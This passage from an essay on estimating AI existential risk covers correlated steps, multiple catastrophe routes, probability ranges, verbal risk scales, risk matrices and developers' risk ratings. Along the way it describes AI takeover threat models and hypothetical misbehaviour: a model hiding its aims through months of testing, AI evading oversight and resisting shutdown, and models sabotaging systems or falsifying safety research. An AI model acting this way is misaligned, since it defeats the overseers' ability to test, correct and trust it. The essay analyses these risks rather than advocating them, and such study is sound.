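The probabilities of different steps can also move in opposite directions. Suppose there are two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, and one is always high when the other is low. The risk is then always 9 per cent, whereas it would average 25 per cent if the two probabilities were unrelated. AI might work like this to some extent, because governments and companies have more reason to be careful if alignment proves to be obviously hard. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, though he also lists ways these could fall short.

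In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suggests that a sudden jump in AI capabilities, general incompetence in society, or Yudkowsky being right about most things might connect the steps in his own argument. He doubts that the difficulty of alignment actually has much to do with how soon the technology arrives or how well society responds. But he is sympathetic to Soares's view that a trillion-dollar disaster and the loss of all control go together more closely than Carlsmith's figures allowed. Raising premise 5 from 40 per cent to 80 per cent would double his result to about 10 per cent.

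His remedy is to make the common cause a separate premise. In the three-step example, an analyst would first ask whether we live in a world where all the steps are likely, then calculate the risk for each answer and average the two: 0.5 × 72.9% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 36.5%.

Researchers can lose these connections when they combine the answers of several people. Suppose an analyst trusts Carlsmith and Soares equally. Their results from the six-premise version are 5 and 69 per cent, and the average is 37. If she instead picks one of the two men's figures at random for each premise and multiplies, she gets 23 per cent on average. By mixing them she has created imaginary experts who share Soares's pessimism about alignment and Carlsmith's optimism about everything that follows. She should keep each person's answers together unless she has reason to think that his errors on one step tell her nothing about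 his errors on another. (All this assumes that an analyst can say how likely each possible value is. If she can't, she could give every step an interval instead.)

### More than one route

Carlsmith's figure is also a lower bound, as he says. AI could disempower humanity even if one of his premises is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive to. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. That still leaves out every catastrophe in which AI systems don't seek power, including those where people use obedient systems to do terrible things. Bentham's Bulldog puts the risk from misuse at 8 per cent, three times his own figure for misaligned AI.

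To allow for several routes, an analyst multiplies the steps along each one and then adds the routes up. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a small example for existential catastrophe, with two paths that share their first half:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that somebody develops transformative AI, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. On one path the AI is badly aligned, with probability p₃. On the other it is well aligned but not corrigible, meaning it won't let people correct it, with probability p₄. The factor (1 − p₃) prevents the same case from being counted twice. If the four probabilities are 80, 50, 30 and 30 per cent, the paths contribute 12 and 8.4 percentage points, for a total of 20.4 per cent. Multiplying all four together, as if they were steps in a single chain, would wrongly give 3.6 per cent.

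Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, go further and classify every way in which AI could be involved in the death of all or almost all humans. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, as his fellow mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recounts. The classification depends on who, if anyone, intends to kill:

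- **Nobody.** Robots acquire legal rights, outcompete people in business and politics, and replace farmland with solar panels until most people starve.
- **States.** Countries programme fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and one retaliation sets off the next.
- **Institutions.** A robotics company at war with governments releases a lethal germ after vaccinating its own staff.
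- **Individuals.** A small group that wants humanity gone gets AI systems to help.
- **AI itself.** The intention to kill belongs to the AI, which is the case closest to Carlsmith's.

The scenarios are illustrations, and some are rather fanciful, but the five headings cover every possibility by logic alone. Critch and Tsimerman put any event that fits several headings under the first one that applies, so the probabilities can be added. If each route had a 4 per cent chance, the total would be 20 per cent, and somebody who thought only about murderous AI would miss four fifths of it. The scheme covers only deaths, so it leaves out a future in which AI systems permanently disempower people but keep them alive, which Carlsmith's model includes.

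Long lists of routes tend to inflate an estimate, whereas long chains of steps tend to lower it. If an analyst divides the five routes into ten but still gives each one 4 per cent because that feels cautious, her total doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. People who answer in whole percentages are especially prone to this, since twenty far-fetched scenarios at 1 per cent each already add up to 20 per cent. Harms gives an extreme example of careless splitting, in which someone considers each of the next hundred years separately and thinks a 99 per cent chance of humanity surviving superintelligence sounds about right for any given year. Those answers imply a 63 per cent chance of extinction over the century.

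Whether the danger is one chain or several routes matters for policy even when the numbers are doubtful. In a chain, halving the probability of any one step halves the whole risk, so a government can choose whichever step is easiest to block. With five routes at 4 per cent each, halving one lowers the total only from 20 per cent to 18. If Carlsmith's argument described the entire danger, good alignment research could in principle remove nearly all of it. Critch and Tsimerman's list includes dangers that alignment would not remove, such as an owner using an obedient AI to release a plague.

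### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

An analyst can choose every step with care and still have the wrong model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this in calculations of very small risks. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion, they point out, really gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

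P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. In their example there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

One in a thousand is a generously low error rate to assume. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite studies suggesting that hospitals get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it.

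An argument about AI is far more likely to be flawed than a calculation in particle physics. Suppose a sceptic's argument puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the argument is sound. If the risk is 10 per cent when the argument is unsound, the total risk is (0.9 × 0.1 per cent) + (0.1 × 10 per cent), or about 1.1 per cent. That is about eleven times the sceptic's estimate, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. The same correction changes a figure like Carlsmith's much less, and it lowers very high estimates.

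| Risk if the argument is unsound | Argument gives 0.1% | Argument gives 5% | Argument gives 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 4.6% | 85.6% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.5% | 86.5% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 9.5% | 90.5% |

*(Each argument has a 90 per cent chance of being sound.)*

The 90 per cent chance that the argument is sound is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues suggest dividing it into the chances that the underlying theory is adequate, that the model applies it properly, and that the calculations are correct. For AI, the calculations are the smallest concern. If the chances are 70 per cent for the theory, 80 per cent for the model and 99 per cent for the calculations, the whole argument has only a 55 per cent chance of being sound, and the sceptic's estimate rises from 0.1 per cent to 4.5 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the assumed 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if the argument fails,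 and no model supports that number. The correction is a good reason to distrust a very small estimate, but it can't provide a reliable replacement.

A sceptic who accepts the 10 per cent has to be about 99 per cent sure of his argument to keep the total at 0.2 per cent. Two independent arguments, each 90 per cent likely to be sound, would be enough, because both would fail only one time in a hundred. But independent arguments are hard to find. An argument from the slow pace of past technologies and another from the ease of switching machines off may both depend on AI remaining a tool, and if it doesn't, both fail. People who are nearly certain of doom have the same problem when all their arguments depend on alignment being hard.

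## Stating the risk as a range, a word or a bucket

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence and now works on alignment at Anthropic. According to If Anyone Builds It, an interviewer speaking to him in 2023 guessed that his own p(doom) was between 10 and 90 per cent, though he hadn't tried very hard to pin it down. Leike answered that he would probably give the same range.

Leike's range of 10 to 90 per cent is wide, but it excludes many estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave extinction a 0.38 per cent chance and the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent. Carlsmith first put the chance of his existential catastrophe at 5 per cent. These estimates all fall below the range, as do those of about half the researchers who answered AI Impacts in December 2024. Yudkowsky's estimate, at over 95 per cent, falls above it. They weren't all estimating the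 same thing, but the gaps are large. The range still includes everything from odds of 9 to 1 against catastrophe to 9 to 1 in favour.

### What people mean by a range

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used the same two limits in his 2022 essay *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* He wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 per cent or above 90, assuming that somebody builds transformative AI soon and with methods like today's. His range covers the estimates he finds reasonable for other people to hold, since he thinks the arguments on both sides are too weak to justify near-certainty. Someone could agree with him and still have a firm figure of their own.

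In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, how likely human extinction was as a result of "badly done AI". Legg expressed his own uncertainty as a range, answering "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within about a year of human-level AI, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He was willing to give exact figures when he thought he had grounds for them, and in the same interview he put the probability of human-level AI arriving at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050.

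Some people state only one limit. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as putting the risk "as high as 20%", which is a ceiling, whereas Hubinger's ">10%" is a floor. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said only that the probability isn't zero, which is consistent with almost any estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives both a best guess and a floor. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him as thinking doom is 70% likely and that people who put it below about 20% are "being very unreasonable". The two numbers together are more informative than either alone, because they separate what he believes from what he thinks the evidence rules out.

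Readers often reduce a range to its midpoint. The campaign group PauseAI publishes a list of estimates that appears to run from highest to lowest. Karnofsky and Leike, who each gave a range of 10 to 90 per cent, come just before and just after Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, who gave 50 per cent. The midpoint of their range would put them there, but neither man said that catastrophe was as likely as not.

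A wide range can also conceal several narrower ones. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a draft list of published figures up to 2023, includes three estimates by the alignment researcher Adam Gleave of the chance that AI would "cause a significant risk of harm". In 2019 he put it at 60 to 70 per cent with no work on AI safety, 30 to 40 per cent with a middling amount, and 10 to 20 per cent with the best realistic effort. If he had said only "10 to 70 per cent", he would have sounded nearly as unsure as Leike. Most of that spread would have come from uncertainty about how much safety work people will do, and very little from uncertainty about the danger at a given level of effort.

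Leike was also more definite about a narrower question. Filan (2023), in *24*, an episode of a podcast on alignment research, asked him why he was optimistic about OpenAI's plan, which was to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and have it work out how to align superintelligence. Leike gave an 85 per cent chance that some version of the plan would succeed, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. (A play-money prediction market gave 15 per cent, but it was asking about success within four years.)

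Leike's two answers from 2023 are consistent at the low end of his range but barely at the high end. Suppose the plan has a 15 per cent chance of failing, and 60 per cent of failures end in catastrophe. Suppose also that aligned AI still carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, for example from misuse. The total risk is 0.15 × 60 + 0.85 × 10, or 17.5 per cent. For the total to reach 90 per cent, 88 per cent of successes would have to end in catastrophe, even if every failure did. That is possible, since another company could lose control of its AI before the plan succeeds, but someone so optimistic about the plan probably wouldn't expect that. Leike could probably have lowered his upper limit by working out what his other beliefs implied.

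### Finding a bucket

A researcher who can't defend an exact probability can instead choose a bucket, which is one of a few probability ranges fixed in advance. Suppose an AI researcher named Dana wants to do this.

**She defines the event** as human extinction or permanent disempowerment, caused by AI, by the end of 2050, allowing for whatever precautions she expects people to take. Without those details, she could end up answering several different questions.

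**She compares it with known odds.** For each chance event in the table, she asks herself whether the catastrophe is more or less likely.

| Chance event | Probability | The catastrophe seems to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss of a coin | 50% | Less likely |
| A six on one roll of a die | 17% | Less likely |
| Four heads in a row | 6% | Hard to say |
| A double six with two dice | 3% | Hard to say |
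| Seven heads in a row | 0.8% | More likely |
| Ten heads in a row | 0.1% | More likely |

Emotionally neutral comparisons are best. PauseAI's list includes ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette, which comes to 84 per cent if the player spins the cylinder each time. One pull has the same odds as rolling a six, but the thought of a gun may raise people's estimates, just as a list of freak accidents may lower them.

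**She discards the bands she can't defend.** Her bands are below 0.1 per cent, 0.1 to 1, 1 to 10, 10 to 50, and above 50. Her comparisons gave a range of 0.8 to 17 per cent, which overlaps three of them. To choose between the three, she works out what each implies about the risk from AI able to overpower humanity. She gives a 60 per cent chance that such AI will exist by 2050, and ignores other routes to catastrophe. For the total to be below 1 per cent, the risk if such AI exists would have to be under 1.7 per cent (0.01 ÷ 0.6). She drops that band because she knows of no method of control that would make her 98 per cent sure of avoiding catastrophe. For the total to be above 10 per cent, the risk if such AI exists would have to be over 17 per cent. She drops that band too, because she expects weaker systems to fail visibly first and developers to fix most of what goes wrong. This leaves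 1 to 10 per cent.

Her answer is the range she has not ruled out, 1 to 10 per cent. A colleague who trusts developers less might be unable to rule out the next band up and would have to say 1 to 50 per cent, which is a perfectly good answer.

She states her confidence in the band separately. It is low, because there is little direct evidence and well-informed people disagree. Somebody could put the chance of rolling a double six in the same band with complete confidence. By saying her confidence is low, she tells her audience that she wouldn't be surprised if her estimate moved to a different band next year.

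**She says what evidence would change her estimate.** The middle of her band on a logarithmic scale is about 3.2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 31. From there, her estimate would rise above 10 per cent after a finding about 3.4 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, and fall below 1 per cent after a finding about 3.2 times as likely in a safe world as in one heading for catastrophe.

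Scribner lists abilities that AI would need before people could lose control of it, such as planning over long periods without help, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Dana expects planning to improve whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so better planning would hardly change her estimate. If a model hid its aims through months of testing and its developers found out only by luck, she might consider that four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. That would raise her figure from 3.2 to nearly 12 per cent, which is in the next band. She might lower her figure if models had all the abilities on Scribner's list for several years and never used them against anyone. Leike's change from 60 to 85 per cent took evidence of about the same strength, almost four times as likely if the plan works as if it doesn't.

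Buckets can exaggerate small changes and hide large ones. If Dana's underlying estimate rose from 9 to 11 per cent, she would change bands and appear to have changed her mind, but an eightfold rise from 1.1 to 9 per cent would leave her in the same band. She can reduce the problem by saying which end of the band she is nearer to. The choice of bands may also influence her answer, as the number of answer boxes can in surveys.

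### Scales that give words a number

Most people state risks in words, and organisations that depend on forecasts have long tried to give those words definite meanings. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that an official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

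Kent proposed five terms between impossibility and certainty. "Almost certain" meant 93 per cent, give or take about 6; "probable" meant 75, give or take 12; and the lowest term, "almost certainly not", meant 7, give or take 5. Not all of his colleagues welcomed this. He called those who liked definite odds the mathematicians and those who preferred to choose their words freely the poets.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. The likelihood scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1 per cent) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100 per cent). The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Dana's separate statement of confidence follows the same idea.

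The UK's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified government assessment, sorts emergencies such as floods and terrorist attacks into five numbered bands of likelihood. The three scales treat rare events very differently.

| Probability | Kent | IPCC | UK register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | No term | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) | 1 (below 0.2%) |
| 0.5% | No term | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) | 2 (0.2–1%) |
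| 3% | Almost certainly not (2–12%) | Very unlikely (0–10%) | 3 (1–5%) |
| 22% | Probably not (20–40%) | Unlikely (0–33%) | 4 (5–25%) |
| 50% | Chances about even (40–60%) | About as likely as not (33–66%) | 5 (above 25%) |
| 95% | Almost certain (87–99%) | Very likely (90–100%) | 5 (above 25%) |

A 5 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, and on Kent's the correct forecast is that it will "almost certainly not" happen. Both descriptions are accurate, but they would mislead most listeners, because in ordinary speech people call something very unlikely when they mean that nobody needs to plan for it. Most people would refuse to board an aeroplane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that even a 5 per cent risk of extinction should cause extreme alarm and is far more than enough to justify shutting down AI research.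 That conclusion needs further argument, but calling the risk "very unlikely" makes the conclusion sound absurd before listeners have heard the argument.

Neither scale was designed to distinguish between small probabilities. Kent's readers wanted to know whether an invasion was coming, and the IPCC's mostly want to know how sure scientists are that something is true. For those purposes, the difference between 60 and 90 per cent matters far more than the difference between 1 per cent and one in a million, both of which fall under the IPCC's lowest term. The IPCC recognised this problem, and its 2021 report separately discusses what it calls low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, such as the collapse of ice sheets.

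The UK register's bands suit rare disasters better than bands of equal width would, because each upper limit is about five times the one below it. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number who would die, so for a disaster of a given size, moving up one band means roughly five times as many expected deaths. On a scale with ten bands of ten percentage points each, 0.01 and 9 per cent would share the lowest band, though one is 900 times the other. The register is weaker at the top, where 26 and 99 per cent get the same number. A scale on which each step multiplies the odds by ten (1 to 100, 1 to 10, even, 10 to 1, 100 to 1) would work at both ends.

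The register has a different problem with AI, which is time. Its 2023 edition assesses malicious attacks over two years and other emergencies over five. The median LEAP expert gave an AI-related global catastrophe a 10 per cent chance by 2100 if progress is rapid. Spread evenly over the 74 years from 2026, that is about 0.7 per cent in any five, which belongs in the register's second-lowest band. (Few forecasters would spread it evenly, but the register has no band for "later".)

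Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or less likely than once in 100,000 years. AI would meet the likelihood threshold even on a sceptic's figures, since the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent by 2100 is roughly one in 20,000 a year, five times the minimum. The two-year limit is therefore more likely to exclude it. Mengesha and colleagues also note that the register treats AI as something that gradually worsens other risks, not as a possible emergency of its own.

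### How readers take the words, and what rounding costs

Readers interpret probability words in their own way even when the words have official definitions. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, showed members of the public in 24 countries sentences from the IPCC's reports and asked what probability each conveyed. People's answers were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. They put "very likely" below 90 per cent and "very unlikely" above 10 per cent. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their answers closer to the definitions. An earlier American study by Budescu and other colleagues had found that giving readers the table of definitions wasn't enough, so the number has to be in the sentence itself.

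For AI risk, this pull towards the middle could partly offset the tendency to read "very unlikely" as "ignore it". Severity may have a similar effect, since the psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a worse outcome. A writer who has a number in mind can avoid both errors by printing it, which is safer than relying on them to cancel out.

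Words and bands also lose information the forecaster had. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. They rounded each forecast to the nearest category on scales like those intelligence analysts use, then scored the rounded forecasts against what happened. Rounding consistently reduced accuracy, most of all for the best forecasters. The loss didn't come only from extreme probabilities or short-term questions.

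A score based on squared errors can hide how much rounding matters for rare events. If the right probability is *p*, a forecaster who reports *q* instead adds (*p* − *q*)² to her average loss. One forecaster might round 45 per cent to 50, while another turns 0.4 per cent into "very unlikely", which her reader takes as 5 per cent, the middle of the IPCC's range. Scored at 50 and 5 per cent, they add similar losses, 0.0025 and about 0.0021, even though the second probability is now more than twelve times too high.

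| | 45% becomes 50% | 0.4% becomes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, squared error | 0.0025 | 0.0021 |
| Average loss, logarithmic score | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| Expected deaths overstated by a factor of | 1.1 | 12.5 |

The two mistakes are about equally bad by squared error, but the second is seven times worse by the logarithmic score. The second mistake would matter even more to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

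Rounding probabilities to words does further damage when a forecast has several steps, because an analyst can't multiply words. If an argument has three steps and each is "likely" on the IPCC's scale given the ones before, the conclusion's probability could be anywhere from 29 per cent (0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66) to 100 per cent.

It is doubtful how far Friedman and colleagues' result applies to AI, because their forecasters answered many questions and soon learned the outcomes, so they could check whether their fine distinctions were accurate. Nobody has shown that anyone can tell a 4 per cent chance of extinction from a 6 per cent one, and Christiano, who says 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another, would lose little by rounding. A forecaster can publish both a band and the single figure she would use if she had to pick one. This takes little extra effort and lets others use the figure in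 calculations.

### Risk matrices

Governments and companies often combine a band for likelihood with a band for severity in a grid called a risk matrix. Each risk goes into a cell, which determines its priority. The risk analyst Tony Cox examined the mathematics of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of risks, and that it sometimes ranks the smaller risk higher.

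For example, an invented matrix might use the UK register's five bands for likelihood and the following five levels for severity: up to 10 deaths, up to 100, up to 1,000, up to 10,000, and more than 10,000. The score is the likelihood band times the severity level.

| Risk | Probability (band) | Deaths (level) | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% (4) | 110 (3) | 12 | 6.6 |
| B | 4.9% (3) | 990 (3) | 9 | 48.5 |
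| C | 30% (5) | 150 (3) | 15 | 45 |
| D, human extinction | 0.9% (2) | 8 billion (5) | 10 | 72 million |

A scores higher than B, although B would be expected to kill seven times as many people on average. This happens because A is just above the edge of a likelihood band and B is just below it, while both fall in the same severity level even though B would kill nine times as many people if it happened. Narrower levels would reduce this kind of error but wouldn't remove it.

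C and D show a worse problem. Extinction ranks below an accident that kills 150 people, because 10,001 deaths and 8 billion both fall in the top severity level. Many severity scales have an open top like this, including the Delphi study's, whose highest level started at a million deaths. Adding a level for each further factor of ten would help, but the matrix would still give the largest disasters far too little weight, because it multiplies level numbers, which rise by only one when deaths rise tenfold. Adding the level and band numbers works better than multiplying them if every level and every band stands for the same factor, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities.

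Cox also showed that matrices do worst when more severe risks are less likely. For such risks, he wrote, they can be "worse than useless", meaning they lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks follow this pattern, since fraud and system failures are common, while extinction is both the least likely outcome and the worst.

Mengesha and colleagues object more broadly that a government can rank a risk correctly and still prepare for the wrong thing. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus that people could pass on without symptoms, and the plans hadn't allowed for that. Mengesha and colleagues still accept coarse ratings. Their own method rates the capabilities a government would need in a crisis, using yes-or-no questions and three-point scales. They argue that with few raters, a reliable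 order is more useful than a detailed but noisy one. They don't combine the ratings into one score, so a capability's high mark on one test can't make up for failing another. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so it is too early to say how well the method works.

### What developers and regulators write

AI companies now publish risk ratings for their own models, mostly in words. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later disaster more likely, for instance by falsifying safety research. In April, Anthropic judged the corresponding risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. In that model's system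 card (the document that describes a model and its tests), it judged catastrophic risks to be low.

"Very low" doesn't specify a percentage. It could suggest anything up to 10 per cent to a reader who compares it with the IPCC's "very unlikely", but less than 0.2 per cent to one who compares it with the UK register's lowest band. "Higher than for earlier models" doesn't specify the size of the increase, which could be from one in a million to two in a million or from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Readers also can't check such ratings afterwards, because only a disaster would count as evidence against them.

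Anthropic was rating particular models under the safeguards then in place, while Hubinger's figure of over 10 per cent covered the next decade and every developer, so the ratings do not imply a low p(doom). Hubinger can hold both views, and he did say that the risk from today's models is low. Small risks per model also add up. If each new model carried an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, a rating of "very low" would seem fair every time, but the chance of catastrophe across 20 models would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5 per cent.

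The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also allows risk estimates in words. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but they may give the estimate as a score such as "moderate", as a matrix, or in numbers.

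Signatories to the code normally define tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The code requires these tiers to be measurable and based on what a model can do, though a company may add other criteria, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. For example, a tier for biological weapons might begin where a model can guide a novice through a step that normally takes expert training. Testers can check that, which is an advantage over a probability nobody can verify. But a tier describes an ability, so two models in the same tier could pose very different risks if one company guards its model well and the other lets anyone download it. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

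### Sorting futures by how hard the problem is

Anthropic took another approach in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Instead of estimating the probability of catastrophe, it grouped possible futures by how difficult it will be to make advanced AI safe:

- **Optimistic.** Existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and catastrophe through a failure of safety is very unlikely. The main dangers are misuse and the upheaval that automation brings.
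- **Intermediate.** Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic.** Nobody can control a system much more capable than people are, so nobody should build one.

In the first future, a company like Anthropic can focus on speeding up good uses of AI. In the second, alignment research makes the most difference. In the third, the job is to collect proof that the problem can't be solved and persuade the world to stop. Anthropic said it wanted to find out which future we are in, and planned research that would be useful across the range.

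Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts people into four groups by their reasoning about whether outside control of AI is enough. The groups are those who think it is enough, those who think the problem is solvable with effort, those who think outside control is inadequate, and those who think alignment is unsolvable and doom nearly certain. This is more useful than sorting by number alone, since people can give the same figure for opposite reasons.

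Someone who groups futures this way still has to judge how likely each one is. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent in the optimistic future, 10 per cent in the intermediate one and 80 per cent in the pessimistic one. If she gives the three futures probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 per cent, her total risk is 0.3 + 5 + 16, or about 21 per cent. If she moves 15 points from the pessimistic future to the optimistic one, the total falls to about 9.5 per cent. The total depends mostly on the probability she gives the pessimistic future, and the list of futures doesn't help her choose it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford put a probability on each of 13 futures, as AI Impacts recounts. The five in which AI causes an existential catastrophe came to about 25 per cent, over half of it from a rogue AI that takes control of the world without killing everyone. He has since revised his figures.

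Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic futures could look like the optimistic ones until somebody builds very powerful AI. Suppose today's models would have a 95 per cent chance of behaving well in an optimistic future and a 90 per cent chance in a pessimistic one. Good behaviour would then favour the optimistic future by only 95 to 90, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of which one we face.

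Much of Leike's optimism in 2023 rested on evidence of this kind. He told Filan that language models already knew a lot about what people value, and that training them on human feedback had worked better than he expected. He didn't think that method would work for superintelligence, because people can't judge work they don't understand. But he thought that extensions of it, such as having AI help people check difficult work, had a good chance of aligning an AI about as capable as a human researcher. The good behaviour of current models is stronger evidence that this more modest goal can be met than that superintelligence can be aligned.

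## Intervals of probability and measures of ignorance

Dana settled on a band of 1 to 10 per cent, but she started from a single figure inside it, 3.2 per cent, to work out what evidence would change her estimate. Some philosophers and statisticians would tell her to drop the single figure. They think her credence is the whole band, and that it should be when her evidence is so thin. Theorists call this imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on it starts with the economist John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that not every probability has a numerical value.

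### A set of credences

Formally, an imprecise belief is a set of probability functions, each of which gives an exact probability to every claim the person has a view on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members all have exact opinions. A claim's lower value is the lowest probability any member gives it, and its upper value is the highest. For Dana, these are 1 and 10 per cent for catastrophe, and therefore 90 and 99 per cent for avoiding it.

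When new evidence arrives, each member updates separately by the ordinary rules of probability. In Dana's example, a model is found to have hidden its aims through months of testing, which she considers four times as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. The member at 1 per cent goes from odds of 1:99 to 4:99, or 3.9 per cent. The member at 10 per cent goes from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31 per cent. Dana's new interval, 3.9 to 31 per cent, is three times as wide in percentage points, but the odds at the top are still eleven times those at the bottom.

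Exact probabilities for separate events can also give an interval for the chance of at least one, if nobody knows how the events are connected. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0 per cent from weapons and cyberattacks. The chance of at least one of these is 21.5 per cent if the second never happens without the first, 42.5 per cent if they never happen together, and 38 per cent if they are independent. Without evidence about the connection, an analyst can only say that the chance is between 21.5 and 42.5 per cent. Similarly, if each of three steps in a chain has a probability of 40 to 60 per cent given the ones before, the chance of all three is between 6.4 and 21.6 per cent.

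### Why thin evidence might not support a number

The philosopher James Joyce is a leading defender of imprecise credences. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, quotes him as calling them "the proper response to unspecific evidence", and gives an example of such evidence before arguing against the view. A stranger on the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It seems wrong to put the probability that the next object will be toothpaste at 54 per cent, 18 per cent or any other exact number, and thinking faster wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't single one out.

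Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much of it there is). Someone who has seen a coin land heads on 50 of 100 tosses should give heads a probability of 50 per cent. Someone who knows nothing about a possibly biased coin might also say 50 per cent, because nothing favours either side. Imprecise probability can represent the difference by giving heads a probability of exactly 50 per cent for the familiar coin and a range of 0 to 100 per cent for the unknown one.

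Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the difference shows up when new evidence arrives. By Laplace's rule of succession, one more head moves the estimate for the familiar coin from 50 to 50.5 per cent, while a first head moves the estimate for the unknown coin from 50 to 67 per cent. This reply works for learning, but it doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the familiar coin. In a problem by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if red is likelier than blue, and the second only if blue is likelier than red, so no exact probabilities fit both. An interval of 0 to 67 per cent for blue can accommodate them. Whether these choices are sensible is disputed, since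 people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

A person who tries to express complete ignorance with exact probabilities can also contradict herself, as Chandler argues in general terms in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. To take an invented example, suppose we know only that some AI ability doubles every one to four years. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, the chance that it is under two years is one in three. But we could also describe the ability as growing at a rate of between a quarter and one doubling a year. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the chance that it is above one half, which is the same event, is two in three. Using the set of all possible distributions avoids this contradiction, because the set is the same under either description.

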